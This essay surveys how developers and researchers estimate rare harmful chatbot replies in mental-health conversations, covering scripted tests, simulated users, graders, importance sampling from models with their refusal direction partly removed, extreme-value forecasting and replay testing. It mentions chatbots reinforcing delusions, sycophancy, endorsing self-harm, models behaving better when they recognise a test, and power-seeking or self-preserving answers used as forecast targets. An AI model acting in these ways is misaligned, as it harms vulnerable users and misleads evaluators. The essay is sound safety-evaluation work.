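The way OpenAI chose the test conversations probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI built the tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania around the existing models' mistakes, which lowers the old model's score by design. This also favours the new model, because the tests include the failures OpenAI was trying to fix and leave out any that the update introduced. The improvement was smaller on two older self-harm tests in OpenAI's system card addendum, where failures fell by less than half, from 12.6% to 6.7% when users expressed intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% when they asked for instructions.

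Multiplying the test's 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm by the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning gives 135 failures per million users a week. The real number is presumably lower because the test is harder than ordinary use, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is lower by a factor of two or a hundred.

The graders also limit what these tests can show. OpenAI scores the tests with language models that are meant to reproduce clinicians' judgment, but the clinicians often disagreed with each other. A score of 97% on emotional reliance therefore means that OpenAI's grader accepted 97% of the model's replies, and some clinicians would probably object to more than 3% of them.

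Outside testers may find weaknesses that the developer's own tests don't cover. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a lab at MIT found OpenAI's new model much better in conversations that mimicked mental health crises, but still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's own test showed the largest improvement in a closely related area. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different conversations and may come from different versions of the model.

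OpenAI released a newer and much broader test, MentalHealthBench, in September 2026, after developing it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria from clinicians in 22 countries, or about four criteria per conversation.

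Weighted criteria are good for measuring quality, since a reply can be safe but still cold or useless. They are less suited to counting rare failures. An average score of 80% could mean that every reply scored 80%, or that four in five were perfect and the rest scored zero. The test is also so broad that it includes few conversations of any one kind. If its 1,215 conversations were spread evenly over 19 languages, each language would have about 64, and a model that made no serious mistakes in those 64 could still have a failure rate of up to 4.7% in that language.

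*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) shows that such test sets do little to distinguish good models from one another. It ran 20 models on the 610 conversations relevant to mental health from HealthBench, an older OpenAI test that several companies use in their model reports. Three language models from different companies served as judges, and the leading models were statistically tied. Tied models can still differ greatly in their rates of rare failures. If one model fails in 1% of conversations and another in 2%, the second would harm twice as many people, but a tester would need about 2,300 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

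In all these tests the user's side of the conversation is fixed, so the user can't react to the model being tested. This is true even when the script comes from real people, as in *DelusionEval* (2026). *DelusionEval* takes transcripts from people who reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use, cuts them into windows of up to 20 messages, and has the model being tested answer each user message in turn. Using real users' words is a considerable advantage, but the earlier replies in the transcript come from the chatbot the person was using at the time. The test can therefore show whether a new model would go along with a delusion that another model has already encouraged, but not whether the new model would have let the conversation get that far.

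### How testing with simulated users works

A tester can let the conversation develop by replacing the script with a second language model that plays the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of its models, has sections on MentalHealthBench and on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, so at least one large developer now uses both methods.

The tester first chooses whom to simulate. SIM-VAIL, the method in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), creates 30 profiles by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as approval for a risky decision. For VERA-MH, a test of suicide risk, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten profiles written by clinicians. Each profile specifies the user's level of suicide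 risk, from none to immediate, and how open the user is about it. Such a grid ensures the test includes people who only hint at their intentions, whom a tester writing prompts freely might forget.

Tests differ in how tightly their instructions constrain the simulator. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a language model plays each of 30 personas twice through 16 turns of rising distress, once with ordinary distress and once with a delusional belief added, so that the tester can see what the delusion changes. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) gives its simulated teenagers more freedom. Each message depends on the chatbot's last reply, and the teenager can accept or resist a limit only after the chatbot has set one.

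The two models then talk to each other, usually for 10 to 20 turns. Testers mostly reach the chatbot through the developer interface, but the public uses an app that may have extra safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to both. Transluce found that the models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners with crisis resources.

When the conversation is over, a third language model grades it, and the grading rule can change the result greatly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) has a judge label the risk in each risky message as recognised, partly recognised or missed by the chatbot. If the chatbot recognises at least 60% of these messages, the whole conversation normally counts as "recognized", unless the chatbot misses a message about suicidal planning or action. Below 60%, the conversation can still count as "partially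 recognized" with a weighted score of 0.15, where a partial recognition counts as half. With ten risky messages, a chatbot could reach that score by recognising one, partly recognising another and missing the other eight. The rule is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but a tester who counted any missed message as a failure would report much higher failure rates from the same transcripts.

An automated judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, the majority of expert raters agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That level of agreement is tolerable in a test where models avoided undesirable behaviour only 53.1% of the time, but it would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.6% unless people checked the flagged conversations. Missed failures also raise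 the upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge catches 80% of failures, 500 apparently clean conversations give a bound of 0.75% instead of 0.6%.

The last step, which most published rankings don't need, is to weight the results to the real population. If $f_k$ is the failure rate for users of type $k$, and $w_k$ is that type's share of real crisis conversations, the overall rate is

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

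Suppose half of the simulated users are edge cases, and the model fails 20% of the time with them and 1% of the time with the rest. The raw failure rate is 10.5%. If edge cases make up 2% of real crisis conversations, the weighted rate is 1.4%, and if they make up 10%, it is 2.9%. The developer needs to know how common each type of user is, but for most types nobody has published this. Transluce has made a start with MHUsage, a public dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

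### What simulated tests have found so far

The failure rates in these studies differ widely. *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, a blog post by the therapist epachesky, reports that 10% to 30% of responses on VERA-MH had a high potential for harm, depending on the chatbot. *K-Bench* (2026), which covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse in conversations of up to 20 turns, concludes that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations. Transluce's rates for reinforcing delusions or mania ranged from 2% to 36% among the newest models, which is consistent with either view.

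These studies test different chatbots with different simulated users, and they define failure differently. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often didn't refer people to help. Those chatbots would pass a test that grades only recognition but fail one that requires a referral. I would not read any of these percentages as an estimate of what happens to real users.

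Comparisons between models within one study are more trustworthy, because every model has the same simulated users and judge. Transluce's finding that the newest models reinforce delusions much less than GPT-4o did is hard to explain without a real improvement. But small studies can't support fine rankings. The validation study for VERA-MH used 90 conversations. If three chatbots had 30 each, with one rating per conversation, rates of 10% and 30% would represent three and nine conversations. Their 95% confidence intervals, about 2% to 27% and 15% to 49%, would overlap considerably.

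Even Transluce's evaluation, the largest of its kind, is less conclusive about any one model than its size suggests. Its 50,000 conversations covered 77 model variants, or about 650 each if spread evenly. Those 650 come from 157 simulated users, so each user appears about four times. For a behaviour that never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.46% if repeat conversations with the same user were fully independent, and 1.9% if repeats added no information. Transluce saw almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. For any single model, that rules out a common failure among users like these, but not a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 300.

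The averages can also hide changes that reduce one problem but worsen another. According to epachesky, SIM-VAIL found that some changes reduced openly harmful replies but promoted emotional dependence. The University of Oxford quotes SIM-VAIL's lead author, Veith Weilnhammer, as saying that safety "cannot be captured by a single overall score". A developer who fixes one kind of failure therefore has to test for all the others.

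### Do simulated users behave like people?

The most direct evidence comes from customer service, where a wrong simulation harms nobody and real people are easy to recruit. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people, who carried out 165 tasks with an AI agent, with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real people. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

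The size of the error may not carry over from customers changing a booking to people in a suicidal crisis, but its direction is still worrying. A model can pass a test because a cooperative simulated user accepts its suggestion to call a crisis line, but a real person might say that they called last month and it was useless.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simulated users are also wordier than real users and less likely to end the conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) traces a similar problem to the set-up of a widely used customer service test, where the simulator's instructions fix what the user wants, so the user can't decide against it. In a mental health test, a simulated user's failure to leave can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose the chatbot answers a first mention of suicide with a stiff refusal.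 A real user may close the app and tell nobody else, while a simulated user stays for another fifteen messages, giving the chatbot more chances to respond well. A judge grading the whole conversation may then be satisfied despite the refusal.

Some people talk to a chatbot for much longer than any simulation runs. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* used 20-turn conversations because most of its simulated pilot conversations, which ran for 10 to 30 turns, had converged by about turn 15. They may have converged because the simulator stopped producing anything new. Real delusional conversations often go on for hundreds of messages, and the person may come back the next day with a new idea.

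Testers choose how much simulated users disclose. VERA-MH's three levels of openness cover a sensible range, but a test with equal numbers at each level doesn't show how many real users are at each. If most people in danger only hint at it, the results for the least open profiles should get most of the weight. A wordy simulator also gives the chatbot more clues than a real person would. Sehgal and colleagues had difficulty predicting depression from real chat histories, which suggests that the clues are often sparse.

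Escalation is the hardest user behaviour to simulate, because it depends on what the chatbot does. In *Lost in Delusion*, the simulator's instructions call for more distress as the conversation goes on. This puts every chatbot under the same pressure, but the test can't show whether a chatbot would have calmed someone down early. A simulator that reacts freely avoids this problem, but only if it reacts as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* distinguishes between matching how often users push back and matching how that frequency changes with the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose that real users object to 30% of replies that challenge their beliefs and 10% of replies that endorse them, and that the two kinds of reply are equally common. A simulator that objects to 20% of each kind would match the average, but it would be no use for finding out whether a chatbot should challenge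 a delusion, because it reacts the same way to both approaches.

To check for this, the same work compares users' actual next messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, with what a simulator writes at the same point. This is a much stricter test than asking whether a message looks realistic. For example, the clinicians who assessed *SAFE-Teen*'s messages did not know which simulator had written each conversation, but they knew that all of them were simulated, so their ratings can show which simulator was most convincing but not whether anyone could tell it from a real teenager. *K-Bench* compared its synthetic patients with real conversations between people and AI systems, and describes itself as the first mental health test to do so.

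Better simulators also find more failures. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, trained a simulator against a second model that learned to distinguish its messages from those of real users. In their tests, simulators with additional training exposed far more problems in mental health chatbots than a general-purpose model that had only received instructions. So when a general-purpose simulator finds no failures, the chatbot may be safe, or the simulator's messages may be too bland to provoke any.

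Blandness in simulated users is a particular problem for detecting rare harms, because the people a chatbot harms are likely to be unusual in what they believe, how they write or what they ask for. If simulated users are all somewhat alike, 10,000 of them vary less than 10,000 real people and probably omit the cases that matter, and running the same simulator more often won't add those cases.

Some of the errors make models look worse. SIM-VAIL deliberately puts chatbots under adversarial pressure, and many of Transluce's simulated users are difficult edge cases, so both should find more failures per conversation than ordinary use would produce. The cooperative simulators make models look better, and a model may also behave better than usual if it recognises a simulation as a test. The failure rate from a simulation is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the real rate.

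### Why a simulation can't measure harm

A simulated user can write that it hasn't slept for four days, but it has no life outside the conversation in which it could lose sleep or stop seeing friends. Researchers can give it an inner state that changes during the conversation. In a test case on alcohol use disorder, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) paired AI psychotherapists with simulated patients whose thoughts and feelings shift during therapy. If such a patient gets worse, that is a prediction about how a real one might react. The prediction comes from the researchers' theory and what the language model learned in training, and only data on real patients can confirm it.

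Simulations therefore cannot estimate the third factor in the chain, the probability that a failure leads to harm. A simulation can show that a chatbot told a user to stop taking medication. How many people would stop, and how many of those would end up in hospital, depends on their doctors, families and own judgment. A simulation also misses harm that occurs without any failure, as may have happened in the Rottenberg case, because the judge would approve every reply.

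Defenders of simulation mostly accept this, but reply that the alternatives before release are worse. Transluce points out that a researcher can't ethically try an untested model on suicidal teenagers. It adds that simulations allow comparisons that real use never does, because no two real users have the same conversation. A tester can have the same simulated user talk to last year's model and this year's, or change one detail of that user's story and see whether the reply changes. Long conversations are hard for developers to write by hand, but simulating them takes only computing time.

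I think simulated users can reveal real failures, because the chatbot's replies to them come from the model that the company plans to release. If the model helps a simulated user write a farewell note, the developer knows that it can do so and can fix the problem before anyone gets hurt, without knowing how many real users would have asked. The conversation does need to be plausible, since almost any model will fail if given strange enough inputs, but a clinician can judge that from the transcript.

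The argument is much weaker when a company uses a clean simulation as evidence that failures are rare, because the company would need to know how failure rates in simulation relate to those in real use. A developer could find out by running the simulation on a model that people already use and comparing the results with live traffic. OpenAI's scripted tests suggest that the relationship may differ by topic. Between August and October 2025, failures in suicide and self-harm conversations fell to 39% of their earlier level in the test and 35% in live traffic. Failures involving emotional reliance fell to 6% in the test but only to 20% in live traffic. A developer relying on the test alone would have expected less than a third of the emotional reliance failures that remained.

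## Can the probability of a very rare bad answer be estimated from a small sample?

A chatbot can answer the same message in different ways because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Tests that grade only one or a few answers per prompt can easily miss an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests can miss. The researchers put 313 requests for harmful help to five openly available models. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and then took 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

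| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer, one answer each | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on five of the 313 prompts when they answered each prompt once. Llama did worse than Qwen with repeated sampling, failing at least once in 10,000 tries on about 232 of the prompts.

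The last column doesn't show that these models are dangerous to someone who asks once. That person's risk depends on the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. If that probability is one in 10,000, sending the prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, but a person who sends it once will almost certainly get a harmless reply.

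An automatic judge graded the answers, and its mistakes could also inflate that column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of prompts at least once even for a safe model. Its error rate was probably lower than that, because it flagged only 17.9% of prompts for Olmo. If the judge errs about equally often on every model, false flags explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

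The overall failure rate is again a weighted average, $\sum_x w_x p_x$, now over prompts instead of types of user. Here $w_x$ is the share of messages that consist of prompt $x$, and $p_x$ is that prompt's elicitation probability. Many of the $p_x$ are too small to measure by direct sampling, but importance sampling helps estimate them. Most of the prompts people will send are not in any test set, and extreme-value forecasting is an attempt to account for those.

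### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models as "low probability estimation". Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating how often random inputs would make a particular token a model's top choice. They used tiny models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running about four billion inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these events even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

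Importance sampling is an old statistical technique. Instead of waiting for the released model to misbehave, the tester samples from an altered version that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the released model gives a bad answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version gives one in every five. If the alteration makes every bad answer 2,000 times more likely, each bad answer the tester sees should count as only 1/2,000 of a case. In 500 samples there will be about 100 bad answers, so the estimate is

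$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000}}{500} = 0.0001,$$

which is the true probability. With 500 samples from the released model, the tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing no bad answer at all.

In general, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the released model writes answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the altered version writes it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge calls the answer bad and 0 otherwise. With $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the altered version, the estimate is

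$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

The tester can calculate both probabilities exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. To see why, multiply each possible result by how often the altered version produces it:

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = p.$$

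The $Q(y)$ cancels, so the average is right for any altered version that has some chance of writing every bad answer the released model could write.

Angell and colleagues make the altered version by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text. They take the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts as the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it from the activations. A model altered too strongly produces bad answers that the original would hardly ever produce, so they also blend its token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the strength of each adjustment on a tenth of the prompts and use the same settings for the rest.

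Across the five models, 500 to 1,000 samples from the altered version mostly gave the same estimates as 10,000 direct samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Two further experiments tested for behaviours closer to the harms that chatbot users report. One used 20 harmless but leading prompts to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other used 20 to test for hallucination (making things up). In one sycophancy prompt, the user says that nine-to-five work is outdated and asks the model to agree. In one hallucination prompt, the user asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.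 Endorsing a user's delusion is similar to endorsing a user's opinion about work, so a developer could plausibly use the same method to estimate how often a chatbot endorses delusions, though nobody appears to have published such a test.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers, where the method would be most useful. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up about once in 10,000 direct samples, and one case in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, so agreement with direct sampling is only weak evidence that the method's estimates are accurate. The comparison also left out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so it didn't test the estimates for those prompts, some of which were far below one in a million.

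### When the reweighted estimate goes wrong

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the released model endorses a user's delusion in two ways. Open agreement appears in two of every 100,000 answers, and an admiring question that takes the delusion for granted appears in eight, so the true probability of an endorsement is one in 10,000. In the altered version, suppose open agreement appears in 20% of answers but the admiring question appears in only one of every 100,000.

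A tester who takes 500 samples will see about 100 open agreements and, 99.5% of the time, no admiring questions. The estimate will then be two in 100,000, which is five times too low. In the other 0.5% of studies, an admiring question appears. It counts as eight cases because the released model is eight times more likely to write it, so the estimate jumps to about 1.6%, which is 160 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the average across many studies is correct, but a developer runs only one study, which will almost certainly give an underestimate.

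Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that makes the problem clear. If $r$ is the share of the altered version's answers that are bad, then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large when the altered version rarely gives bad answers. The $\chi^2$ in the second term measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies bad answers, and it is zero if all of them become more likely by the same factor. The standard error is 9% of the true value in the earlier example with even amplification and about 1,100% in the delusion example, although the altered version gives bad answers equally often in both.

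The tester usually can't see this in the data. In 99.5% of studies, all 100 bad answers would carry the same weight, and the calculated standard error would be about 9%. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostics can look normal even when whole groups of bad answers are missing from the sample.

Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 300 tokens is just 5% more likely in the altered version, the whole answer is more than two million times as likely.

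*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports large errors in estimates of how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writes insecure code. In one task, direct sampling put the failure rate at 1.2 in 10,000, but reweighting samples from an altered version of the model gave an estimate about 77 times too low. None of the failing programs found by direct sampling had appeared among the altered version's failures. In another task, a single heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high.

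Reichherzer and colleagues instead compare the model's token probabilities before and after the training that made it safer, then push them in the opposite direction until failures become common. They measure the failure rate at one such point, use the same answers to work out how fast the rate is changing, and follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the safe model. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct counts. Each measurement used about 1,000 graded answers and a larger number of ungraded ones. The straight line is an assumption, however, and the worst estimate was about eight times too low. Reweighting was usually more accurate when the altered model produced nearly all the kinds of failure. A developer can't know beforehand whether it will, but Reichherzer and colleagues calculate both estimates from the same answers, and a large gap between them is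 a useful warning.

Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For events as rare as one in a billion, their method needed far less computing than direct sampling. With 128 samples, about 95% of its estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Most of the events tested were the appearance of one particular token in a short text by GPT-2 or Gemma-2, which made it possible to calculate the true probability. For an event that required three different words and had a probability of about one in 10,000, the method needed roughly twice as much computing as direct sampling because of the retraining.

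Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals and devote more of the remaining sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. This requires no altered version of the model, but the tester still needs a good signal of where an answer is heading. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, a random search that moves step by step towards unusual answers. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

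All of these methods need to find at least some bad answers, or inputs that cause them. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs neither. It fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the distribution's tail would produce the unwanted token. This did worse than importance sampling but better than direct sampling. They remain interested in it because a probability can sometimes be easy to estimate even when no search could find an example. For instance, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a secure hash function, but treating the outputs as random gives the probability of that output.

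A judge's mistakes also distort the estimate more after reweighting. In the example where the altered version misbehaves in one answer out of five, harmless answers are slightly less common than in the released model, so each has a weight of about 1.25, compared with 1/2,000 for a bad answer. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 400 or so harmless answers, the estimate rises from one in 10,000 to about 26 in 10,000. A person should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights, which are few enough to check by hand.

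### Forecasting the worst prompts from milder ones

A good estimate for one prompt may not hold for another, even when both make the same request. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewrites often changed the probability of eliciting a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite.

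Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewriting a request, but direct sampling confirmed that the effect was real. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each prompt 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11 of 100 original requests, and to 61 when each request was replaced by its worst rewrite.

Real users will phrase things in many more than 25 ways. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of a large number of prompts will be from a much smaller number. They estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each prompt in the small set and convert it to a score,

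$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The score rises with $p$, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, shows that the largest values from many kinds of distribution tend towards one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the top end follows a straight line:

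$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small set. Setting $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ then gives the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds,

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

and the corresponding elicitation probability is $\exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a line through these two points instead of ten.

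| Prompt | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | −2.63 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | −1.81 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 0.41 to the score. If the worst prompt's failure probability is written as a power of ten, each increase divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4, then −2.67 and −1.78. A developer whose worst test prompt fails once in 10,000 tries would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about once in 60 tries.

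The many prompts that are less likely than the worst one to produce a bad answer also add to the risk. If the same line holds for all 100,000 prompts and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one bad answer is roughly one in eight. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce the behaviour.

The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the top 1-in-100 prompt had a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the line would be flatter, and the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 prompt would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%. A more dangerous prompt in the test set would therefore lower the forecast. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

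### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had developed them from.

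The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

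*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or waste testing effort. A developer deciding whether to release a model has reason to add a wide safety margin if forecasts are too low one time in three.

To save computing, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the harmful information, rather than the probability that it would give that information in any wording. They also ran a smaller test with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 prompts and mostly 100 answers per prompt. The forecasts were much more accurate in that test, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5. But 100 answers are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 from zero, so the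 test covers only fairly common failures.

The method also worked without hostile prompts. In another experiment, the prompts were 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give its chatbot, and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast probability was off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method.

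Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities that go into a forecast. They split their 7,725 rewritten requests at random, and the estimates from 30% of them accurately predicted how bad the worst of the remaining requests would be. This was easier than forecasting for new users, since most of the remaining requests were presumably rewritten from the same originals as requests in the 30%.

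### From prompts to people

None of these studies estimates the share of users who get a bad answer, let alone the share who come to harm. The main obstacle is that importance sampling reduces the number of answers a tester needs per prompt, but not the number of prompts. Suppose crisis messages get a bad answer one time in 10,000 on average. Every message might carry that same risk, or one message in 1,000 might carry a 10% risk and the others none. In the second case, a test of 500 randomly chosen messages has a 61% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, however precisely it measures the risk of each message it does include.

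Extreme-value forecasting may help if risk rises smoothly from the milder prompts to the worst. It won't help if the dangerous prompts are of a different kind, such as prompts in a language missing from the test set, because the ten highest test scores contain no information about them. Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

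The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. By OpenAI's 2025 figures, about nine million ChatGPT messages a week contained signs of suicidal thinking or planning. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to one week of those messages would require a 9,000-fold extrapolation, and forecasting for a year would require a much larger one.

Most of the experiments use single prompts with single answers, while delusions and dependence develop over long conversations. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their estimator to conversations. A simulated user writes the next message after each reply, and the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its replies. But a conversation with thirty replies has far more tokens than a single answer, so the weights would vary even more. The estimate would also be correct only for people who respond as the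 simulator does, and simulated users tend to be too cooperative. Finally, the altered model may produce conversations that the released model never would, and then most of the samples would carry almost no weight.

The importance sampling studies used small open models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The mathematics also applies to other models, but the tester needs access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators often don't. The forecasting method requires less access because a tester can estimate elicitation probabilities by asking the same question many times, though low probabilities take many more repetitions to estimate.

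Even a perfect estimate of $p_x$ for every prompt would leave the weights $w_x$ unknown. The researchers took their prompts from public test sets or had a language model write them. A set of 313 requests for harmful help doesn't resemble ordinary use. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling what people ordinarily write and estimating failure rates on that, and a developer could go further by applying the same sampling to its users' real conversations.

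## What does replaying real conversations with an unreleased model predict?

OpenAI already tests unreleased models on its users' real conversations, using a form of replay testing it calls Deployment Simulation. It takes a conversation that someone had with an existing model, deletes one of the model's replies, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, the share of bad replies in the replay is a forecast of their share after release. Scripted tests and simulated users require the developer to guess which situations will cause trouble and how common each one is, but replay testing doesn't.

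*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released three GPT-5-series models.

### How a replay works

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product. If the chosen message is the fortieth in a conversation, the new model receives all forty, including the current model's replies, and writes the forty-first.

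Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for types of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any that matter. For each type, the developer writes a grader, which is a set of instructions for a language model that judges the replies. The developer then freezes the graders so that nobody can adjust them later to make the forecasts look better. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that type. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

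This comparison shows how well a replay predicts what the graders will flag, which may differ from how often the model really fails. Suppose a grader wrongly flags five harmless replies in every 100,000. It will probably do so before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even if the model never fails.

Let $D_Y(h)$ be the share of the old model's traffic that consists of conversation history $h$, and $f_X(h)$ the probability that the new model gives a bad reply to that history. The replay estimates

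$$\sum_h D_Y(h)\,f_X(h), \quad\text{while the rate after release is}\quad \sum_h D_X(h)\,f_X(h).$$

Even with a huge sample, the forecast can be wrong for two reasons. People may have different conversations with the new model, so that $D_X$ differs from $D_Y$. The measured $f_X$ may also be wrong because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the product, for example when a search tool returns different results.

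### Which conversations and which failures

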